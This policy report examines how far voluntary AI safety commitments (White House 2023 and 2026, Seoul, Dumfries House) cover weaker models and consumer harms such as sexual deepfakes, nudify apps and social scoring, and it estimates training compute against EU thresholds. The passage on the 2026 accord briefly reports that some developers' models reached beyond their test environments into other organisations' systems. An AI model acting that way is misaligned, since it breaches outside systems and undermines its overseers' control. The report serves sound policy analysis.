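# Extending voluntary AI safety commitments to less capable models and consumer misuse

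## What voluntary AI commitments promise

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes although no law requires it to. The best-known commitments in artificial intelligence are about safety. They cover how developers test a model before release, how they guard it against theft, and what they tell the public about its limits. Since 2023, most of the large American developers have signed at least one. These commitments are a few pages long at most, and they vary widely in what they require of companies.

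Governments usually request these commitments. The White House gathered the pledges of July 2023 and September 2026, and the British and South Korean governments gathered those of May 2024. Governments can secure pledges quickly because they need only a meeting and some signatures, rather than the majority needed to pass a statute. In September 2023 the White House called its pledges "an important bridge to government action" while it drafted an executive order and sought legislation. But pledges can end up replacing the action they were meant to precede. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, warns that treating soft law (norms without legal force) as permanent leads to "a decade of voluntary commitments" that nobody can enforce.

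The documents give some clues about why companies sign, but nobody outside a company can tell which reason mattered most. The 2023 signatories agreed that thorough testing is essential for successful products and public confidence, and the 2026 signatories also mentioned building trust with customers. A joint pledge eases competitive pressure, because a company that spends months on testing loses ground to rivals that have not promised the same. A pledge may also take the place of a stricter law.

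### The models and the harms

Most pledges centre on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that led the field in 2023 is no longer a frontier model, though it can still do everything it did then. A pledge's scope clause states which models or products it covers. Drafters can set the boundary by comparing models with one another or by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

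Much everyday harm comes from weaker systems. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual images, video or audio of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Here it mostly means AI-generated material. Nudify apps, for example, turn ordinary photographs into fake nude or sexual images. If the person is a child, the result is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries, whether or not it is AI-generated. People can make all of this without a frontier model. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can add a classifier, a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Users of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can leave the classifier out.

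Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, with unfair or unrelated consequences for them. For example, a letting agency might track what people post online and refuse flats to those with a low score. The model behind the score may be quite simple, and the harm lies in what the agency does with it. The companies that sign AI pledges are mostly providers, which build or sell AI systems. The letting agency is a deployer, meaning it uses an AI system in its own product or work, and it has not signed a pledge.

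### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made the first set of promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), has eight parts. The companies undertook to:

1. Test models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm, with their own staff and with outside experts. The risks to examine include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools, its capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
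2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models (another word for their trained parameters) against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or provenance data so that people can tell when a picture, video or recording came from AI, along with tools to check whether it came from the company's own system.
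6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limits, its appropriate and inappropriate uses, and its effects on fairness and bias.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. Here the companies also committed "generally" to protecting children and to strengthening the teams that handle abuse of their products.
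8. Build frontier systems that help with large problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and support the training of students and workers.

These promises do not all cover the same models. Red-teaming, the security of weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports apply only to models "within scope", which the scope clause limits to models more powerful than any already on the market. These are also the promises that an outsider could check one model at a time. The promise to protect children has no such limit, but it specifies no task, so a company could honour it in many ways or cite almost anything as evidence that it had.

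The text does not explicitly mention NCII or social scoring. The promise on watermarks comes closest to addressing fake sexual images, but a watermark only helps viewers learn that an image is synthetic. It does not stop a model from producing the image, and the person in it may suffer much the same humiliation even if viewers know it is fake. Social scoring is most closely related to the passages on discrimination and privacy, where the companies promised research and care in general terms but did not rule out any use.

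In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same eight promises, but its scope clause compares a new model with the company's own best model instead of the whole industry's. The text also has a new passage recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing and using AI. That suited the newcomers, several of which mainly sell business software. Two, Adobe and Stability AI, make image generators. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

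The companies meant the 2023 promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress remains at an impasse over AI legislation, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the states have concentrated on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions, so the promises arguably still stand.

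At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These commitments go further than those of 2023 because they include a condition for stopping, but they also concern frontier systems. Later in 2024, a smaller group of companies made a separate pledge on sexual images.

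### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newest American pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

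Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to do four things under it:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (alignment is how far a model behaves as its makers intend), both in training and in use, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the faults;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
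- have an independent committee of the board of directors receive the reports and see that repairs follow.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the point about hacking with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments and in some cases entered other organisations' systems.

The published wording does not cover consumer misuse. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, reproduces most of the two-page document. The risks listed there are "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and hacking by the models themselves. It does not mention sexual imagery, the scoring of people or models below the frontier. Two passages could be read more broadly. The word "like"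 makes the list of risks open-ended, so a company could add sexual misuse to what it monitors, though nothing obliges it to. The opening declaration, that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology safely", is not limited to frontier models, although the four duties that follow are.

The list of signatories is also narrower. Five of the six had already signed the 2023 commitments, and the sixth, xAI, was new to the White House's pledges. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple are missing, as are Adobe and Stability AI, so no signatory's main business is making images.

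Companies face no penalty for breaking the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which normally protects consumers.

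Opinions of the arrangement are divided. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed a path towards self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step", but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, so anyone who wants a wider scope has a place to propose it.

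In early December the companies agreed on deadlines for the pledge with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. (Stan includes Elon Musk's SpaceX among the six companies, while the September reports list Musk's xAI.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

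These dates are firmer than anything in the September text, but sources disagree on how firm they are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as "binding" and adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one. That uncertainty fits better with Stan's account, in which the pledges stay voluntary. For consumer misuse, the roadmaps matter more than whether the pledges are called binding, because each company will have to say in its roadmap which controls it has in mind.

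### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that runs discussions on international affairs, published a much broader document in London, setting out ten principles for AI. Participants had worked on the text in confidential talks after a meeting that King Charles III hosted in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities.

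It is less clear whether those companies have promised anything. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls several of them signatories, but Ditchley writes only of people who contributed. Ditchley states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. By that account, the principles are closer to a statement of shared values than to a pledge in the sense used here.

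The ten principles from King Charles's AI summit cover AI as a whole. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises most of them: AI must serve people and the environment; power over it should be accountable; humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest; systems should be safe, honest and transparent by design; and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. Others concern work and education. Only the call for caution "at the frontier" singles out the strongest models. A nudify app violates several of these principles, and so does a letting agency's secret score. Yet as Constantin summarises them, none of the principles requires a test or a published report, or sets a deadline. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers now had to put them into practice,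 beginning with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

The most detailed promises concern the strongest models. If one of the July 2023 signatories released a small image generator, far from the frontier, that could turn holiday photographs into nudes, the company's promises on red-teaming, watermarks and public reports would not apply to it. Neither would the controls and audits of the Joint Commitment. The Dumfries House Principles would apply, but they do not specify what to test or block.

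## Finding which models and products produce sexual deepfakes

Before a company can make a commitment on sexual deepfakes, it has to find out which of its products help to make or spread them. Besides an image generator, a deepfake may depend on a store that sold an app, a service that kept a website online and a network that ran an advertisement. Companies that signed the White House pledges run all of these.

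### From training data to the phone screen

A developer makes a base image model by training it on a very large collection of pictures, usually from the internet. If the collection includes sexual pictures, the model can learn to make more. If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of pictures) to produce a variant that specialises in a style, a subject or one real person.

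Hosting sites offer these variants for download. App makers put a model behind a simple interface so that customers need no technical skill, and reach them through app stores and advertisements. The resulting pictures then spread on social networks or in private messages.

| Link | Who controls it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer of the base model | Which pictures the model learns from |
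| Base model | The same developer, until it releases the weights | Which requests to refuse, and whether to release the weights |
| Altered variant | Whoever fine-tunes the model, often a private person | What or whom the variant depicts |
| Hosting site | The company that runs the site | Which variants to offer, and to whom |
| App or website | The app maker, with its suppliers of computing, sign-in and payment | What customers can do with a photograph |
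| App store or advertisement | Mainly Apple, Google and Meta | Which apps and adverts reach the public |
| Platform where the image spreads | Social networks and messaging services | What stays up, and for how long |

Many images don't involve all of these links. Someone who runs a downloaded variant at home doesn't need an app or a store, and nobody else sees their requests. At the other extreme, a single owner can control the model, the app and the platform.

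### The Grok episode

That was the situation in the best-measured case, which involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Grok has an account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users inundated the account with requests to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly.

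Outsiders could count the images that Grok posted. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimates that at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a second count. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January and used AI to help sort them, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about three million sexualised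 images in all. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of them showed children.

The two totals are closer than they look, because the New York Times gave a minimum for women only, whereas CCDH included men and children. CCDH's figure for women was just under two million. Sampling error hardly affects CCDH's total, because a random sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65 per cent to within one percentage point. Its figure for children is less certain because it rests on roughly a hundred pictures, about 0.5 per cent of the sample. Chance alone could shift that figure by a fifth in either direction, and any mistakes in the AI-assisted sorting would add further uncertainty.

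Neither number is a count of NCII specifically. "Sexualised" includes bikinis and poses as well as nudity, and CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. But both counts also leave out anything that users made in private. Both count pictures, and one woman may appear in many of them, so neither supports the "3.5 million people" that Sherman (2026) derives from them in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, an opinion piece by a campaigner.

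X's first response, at the start of January, was a warning from its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January, sixteen days after the launch, it added technical restrictions on undressing people. Particle.news also reports that X blocked the feature in places where it is illegal and banned edits that put real people into revealing clothes. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed people after 14 January. CCDH's sample ends on 9 January, so it can't show how well the later restrictions worked.

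Regulators have taken much longer. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January 2026. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In mid-October Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the Grok case.

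Particle.news' *Apple and Google Remove Dozens of 'Nudify' Apps* reports that 35 US state attorneys general pressed xAI over Grok's role. Sherman reports that in late November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, another Musk company, over Grok's sexualised images. xAI also asked a federal court to block Minnesota's law against nudification, but the court refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026).

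### Downloadable variants

Open-weight models leave fewer traces, because people run them on their own computers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, therefore counted models instead of pictures. It found 34,439 model variants on the hosting site Civitai that their uploaders had labelled as depicting a celebrity. People downloaded these variants 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

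The label is loose. Most of the 100 most popular variants depict film and television actors or musicians, and 97 depict women. But uploaders tagged more than 1,000 variants in the full set with "Instagram", and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. An ordinary consumer computer is enough to make a variant from a private person's photographs.

The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger host for AI models of every kind. The variants came from two families of open-weight image models, an older one from Stability AI, one of the White House signatories, and a newer one from Black Forest Labs, released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the variants were for making pictures of identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. They made up 7 per cent of the older family's variants and 29 per cent of the newer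 family's. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper customisation.

The number of these variants used for sexual images is much less certain. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants as "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent as "nude". In the second set, about 260 variants referred to both a real person and sexual content, usually because the person was an adult performer. Both hosts ban sexual depictions of people who have not consented, which gives uploaders a reason to hide what a variant is for, so the tags probably understate sexual use. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images. The number of images made from each download is also unknown, and could range from none to thousands.

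The uploads are concentrated among a few accounts. Of the 2,804 accounts that posted a celebrity variant, half posted only one, while a single account posted 975. A host could slow the supply considerably by banning its few busiest uploaders.

In another test on Hugging Face, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, measured what people ask for by setting up decoy image-editing pages that accepted photographs and instructions but produced nothing. The pages drew more than 1,000 requests in a week, WIRED reported. Of these, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of the sexual requests, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. Women made up 95 per cent of those targets, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests concerned apparent children. Some users may have tried again when no picture appeared, which would inflate the numbers, but repeat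 requests are unlikely to explain such high proportions.

### Apps, websites and advertisements

Nudify apps give the same ability to people who would never download a model. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American advocacy group, searched the Apple and Google stores three times in 2026. In January it found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Apple then removed 28 apps and Google removed 31. By spring TTP was finding such apps again, and it reported in *Dangerous by Design* that the stores' own search suggestions led to more of them.

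The third investigation, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2026), came out on 19 October. Researchers opened four accounts as a 13-year-old American boy, two in Apple's app store and two in Google's, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. They ran 14 searches on every account and tested the first 15 apps from each search, using AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. They found 135 different apps across the four accounts. With parental controls on, they could still reach 24 apps in Apple's store and 51 in Google's. Both companies base age ratings on what developers tell them, and some developers had declared their apps suitable for children of four or nine.

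The count of 135 depends on a broad definition. TTP included apps that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and it did not specify how many could produce full nudity, as EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes. Apple objected that some were mainstream photo and video editors that could not produce such images. Apple tightened its rules three days before publication, and Google suspended some of the apps.

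A narrower test suggests that the problem does not depend on TTP's definition. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could produce intimate images of a real person, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all. Most of these apps are marketed as harmless fun, and many customers no doubt use them that way.

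Others only look harmless. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains that posed as products such as language tutors and fitness coaches. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), after installation each app contacted a server, which determined whether it showed the advertised product or a hidden generator of sexual deepfakes. People who arrived through certain advertisements on Facebook and Instagram apparently got the hidden version, so a store employee who checked the app might have seen nothing wrong. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) links the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025.

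Nudifier websites, which don't need an app store, also get users through advertising. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that Meta ran more than 25,000 adverts for nudifiers in 2025, although some led to scams that never delivered a picture. The sites rely on other large companies too. Mantzarlis (2025) and the investigator Santiago Lakatos examined 85 of them for *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The source code suggested that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites. Google's sign-in service worked on 53.

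### What the $3.9 billion counts

TTP's October report put the revenue of its 135 apps at $3.9 billion and their downloads at 5.5 billion. The revenue figure is far too high to represent the size of the nudify business, though campaigners now quote it that way. Both numbers are estimates by AppMagic, an app analytics firm, and they cover everything the apps have sold worldwide. Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) explains that the apps include conventional photo editors and general image generators. The revenue total therefore includes payments for ordinary edits, such as removing a lamp post from a holiday picture.

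TTP's own earlier totals support this. It attributed about $117 million in revenue to the apps it found in January, and $122 million to those it found in the spring. Sales of fake nudes are very unlikely to have grown thirtyfold by October. More likely, the wider search included a few very popular general apps. Sherman gives Grok as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion, and if the total counts Grok's revenue, it also includes subscriptions bought for ordinary chatbot use. She also describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue, but it is what customers paid for the apps, and the stores keep only a cut.

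For products whose main purpose is undressing people, the more useful figure comes from Mantzarlis and Lakatos, who estimated in July 2025 that the 85 websites may together take in up to $36 million a year. The estimate excludes apps in app stores, and the market may have changed in the more than a year since.

### How many people are affected

The surveys used different questions, so their results cannot be combined into one rate. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 Save the Children survey of young people in Spain, reported by Mantzarlis. One in five said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were under age. This figure is self-reported, so it misses victims who never learned that a picture existed and may include people who had only heard a rumour of one.

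Hawkins and colleagues cite two surveys that predate the Grok episode. In the United States, 15 per cent of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many students can hear about the same case, so the share of actual victims must be much smaller. In Britain, 13 per cent of teenagers said they had "experienced" a sexual deepfake, which may include seeing one as well as appearing in one.

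There is much less doubt that nearly all the victims are women and girls. The Oxford researchers cite an estimate that 99 per cent of sexual deepfakes depict them, and the figure was about 95 per cent both in the researchers' own count of variants and in the requests on the decoy pages. The victims otherwise differ across the supply chain. Downloadable variants mostly depict famous women, while Grok's users used photographs of women from X. The apps have reached schools. In December 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, a mother in Pennsylvania learned that a pupil had used one to make sexual videos of her daughter and five other girls. The store later withdrew the app, but the copy on the mother's phone still worked.

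### The share of frontier companies

Nobody can calculate what share of sexual deepfakes comes from frontier companies' products, because the available figures can't be converted into a common unit. They are counts of pictures for Grok, downloads for the open-weight variants, and downloads and revenue for the apps. Counts also don't reflect severity, since a Grok-edited picture of a woman in a bikini and a pornographic video that a boy or girl made of a classmate each count as one.

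A frontier company's product nevertheless produced the largest batch of sexualised images counted so far, between 1.8 and three million in under two weeks. Small, obscure developers are therefore not the only cause of the problem, but making these images doesn't require a frontier model. The variants in the Oxford study run on consumer computers, and some derive from base models that were already old in 2024. These variants will still work even if the leading companies become more careful.

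The biggest gap in the evidence is whose models the apps run on, because TTP and the Cornell and Georgetown researchers tested only what the apps could do. An app maker might use an open-weight model, train its own, or rent access to a large company's model and conceal the purpose. If renting is common, frontier companies contribute more to sexual deepfakes than the Grok figures suggest, and they could find this out from their own customer records. If most apps use open-weight models, a promise by frontier companies about their own models would hardly affect the apps.

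In either case, the companies that have signed pledges control several parts of the supply chain besides the models. Apple and Google run the app stores, Amazon is among the hosts, Google supplies sign-in, and Meta sells the advertising. A scope clause that lists only models would cover none of these services. xAI had already joined the Seoul commitments when X launched the photo feature, but those commitments did not address this kind of harm.

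## Choosing which models a commitment covers

The 2023 White House pledges define their scope by how powerful a model is, but people can make sexual deepfakes without a frontier model. Drafters of a wider pledge can measure power differently, or they can define its scope by company or by what a product does.

The choice is easiest to judge on particular products. Suppose that a company that has signed a pledge offers four of them in December 2026, and that a hobbyist who has signed nothing posts a fifth:

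- a new flagship model, stronger than anything else on the market, which writes text and makes pictures;
- a small, cheap text model, trained on the flagship's outputs and released just after it;
- an image generator from 2022, which the company still offers;
- a photo-editing feature in the company's chatbot, which runs on an image model from an earlier year;
- the hobbyist's variant of the 2022 generator, fine-tuned to depict one real person.

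The table assumes that the flagship took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that the small model and the image model behind the editing feature each took between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

| Scope clause | Flagship | Small text model | 2022 image generator | Photo-editing feature | Hobbyist's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful than any model now on the market (July 2023 pledge, moving mark) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
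| More powerful than any model on the market in July 2023 (same pledge, fixed mark) | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| More powerful than the company's own best (September 2023 pledge) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| More than 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, or pictures or video from text | Yes | Yes | No, but narrowly | Usually | No |
| Reaches a set level in tests of help with weapons or hacking | Probably | Perhaps | No | No | No |
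| Everything a named company offers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any system that can make realistic images of people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In words only |

The hobbyist's variant fits the last description, but a promise binds only those who make it.

### The two clauses of 2023

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as the models to exceed, along with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, for image generation. The White House's September text uses the company's own best model as the threshold and sets no separate threshold for images. In both texts, the limit applies only to commitments that mention particular models.

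The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means current on the day a company releases a model, the threshold rises with every better model, and the pledge covers a release in December 2026 only if it beats everything already on the market. If it means current in July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4 and DALL-E 2. Many ordinary models have passed those two since, so the pledge would probably cover most of what its signatories release today, including small models. The list of named models suggests a fixed threshold, but the pledge's purpose suggests a moving one, because most of its promises concern dangers that a new and stronger model might bring. The text doesn't name anyone to settle the question, so a company that wants to do less can choose the moving threshold.

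Within days of the signing, Fist pointed out that the clause left out every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrow-purpose systems too (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Fist thought narrow systems also needed regulation, but that pledges from their makers would be "near impossible" to secure, because far more companies can build a narrow system than a frontier one. That is a good reason not to expect signatures from hundreds of app makers. It matters less for the companies that have already signed, since they also make narrow systems.

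The September clause fixes one fault in the July clause, which, with a moving mark, leaves out a company's strongest model yet if that model is only second in the field. The September clause also works fairly well for a company such as Stability AI, whose best-known models are image generators, because it covers each one that beats the company's previous best, however far it is from the industry frontier. For a company whose best model is a large language model, the clause covers hardly any image generators, because few people would call an image generator "overall more powerful" than a model that can write, program and answer questions about physics.

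The order of release can also affect whether a commitment covers a model. A small model that outperforms last year's flagship can be in scope if it comes out a week before the new flagship but not if it comes out a week after, even though people can do the same things with it in both cases.

Both texts also define scope in terms of models but apply their bounty and watermark commitments to "systems within scope", without explaining when a product counts as a system within scope. A company that adds photo editing to its chatbot, as X did with Grok, could argue that it changed a product without releasing a new model.

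### How an ability falls out of scope

If a commitment covers only models that beat the current frontier, it will stop covering new models with a given ability as the frontier advances. Suppose a model stronger than anything else on the market is the first that can turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a convincing nude when its safeguards are off. The company tests the model and publishes a report, as it promised. A few months later, better models are available, and a rival releases one as strong as the first. The rival's model has the same ability, but the promises don't apply to it because it doesn't beat the current frontier. They also don't apply to later models at that level, which are likely to be cheaper and more widely available.

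Open-weight models make this more serious. If the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by three months, for example, an ability that existed only on a few companies' servers in early September would be available for download by early December. By then, a clause with a moving threshold would no longer cover a new model with that ability.

Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem. A pledge whose threshold stays at GPT-4's level covers more models every year, until companies must run a full round of expert testing on models that nobody considers dangerous. Drafters should at least state the date of the comparison, so that signatories know which of these problems they have accepted.

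### The European lines at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP

A training compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, relies on two such thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them.

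Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and a company may prove compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out which of the three chapters matter to whom:

- Above 10²³ FLOP, the chapters on Transparency and Copyright apply. The company documents the model and adopts a policy on copyright.
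- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the chapter on Safety and Security applies as well. The company assesses the model's systemic risks and reduces them.

Both thresholds have exceptions. A versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still count as general-purpose, and the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Without that designation, the safety and security duties don't apply to models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

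For image generators, this leaves mostly documentation requirements. Black Forest Labs, which made the newer of the two image model families in the Oxford study of downloadable variants, has signed the whole Code. But by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified no image model above 10²⁵ FLOP, although it thought a few video models, such as OpenAI's Sora, had probably passed that threshold. Unless Black Forest Labs has since trained a far larger model, only the Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to it.

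xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. The experts who chaired its drafting, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, confine it to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Signatories have to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks, but a photo-editing feature has no separate duties under the chapter.

The general-purpose test could also miss models used in nudify apps. In the Commission's view, a model that can only fill in damaged or missing parts of images isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One way to undress someone in a photograph is to mask the clothes and have a model fill in the masked area. A model specialised in this could therefore fall outside the Code at almost any size, although the EU separately bans sexual deepfake systems.

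### The training compute of an early image generator

The 2022 generator in the example has a real counterpart in Stable Diffusion v1, an early open-weight model. Its developers, Rombach and Esser, in *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, give 150,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of Nvidia processor. To turn hours into FLOP, one multiplies the total chip time in seconds by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that speed that the chips reach in practice:

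150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

The inputs are sound. The model card lists 256 chips, so 150,000 chip hours means about 24 days of training, whereas 150,000 hours of clock time would be 17 years. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* gives the same number of hours and chips. The peak speed is the Commission's figure for this chip. Utilisation is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a range of around 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs, and at 50 per cent the total rises to about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

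Stable Diffusion v1 is therefore 120 to 200 times below the 10²⁵ threshold. The calculation leaves out the ready-made component that interprets the user's text, but that component would have needed more than a hundred times as much compute as the generator to bring the total up to the threshold.

The model is much closer to the 10²³ line. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, and at 50 per cent utilisation that margin reaches just past the line. The classification of one of the Commission's own examples, an image model that trained for 200,000 A100 hours, is similarly uncertain. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and arrives at about 10²³ FLOP, but at 30 per cent the model would come to 6.5 × 10²² and fall below the line. Santalu and Belitz recount in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the Commission first suggested 10²² FLOP and then raised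 the figure tenfold. The lower figure would have avoided the doubt, at least for these two models.

The July pledge used DALL-E 2 to mark the frontier of image generation in 2023, but that model fell far short of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, guessed in 2022 that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100 hours. At 30 per cent utilisation, that is roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

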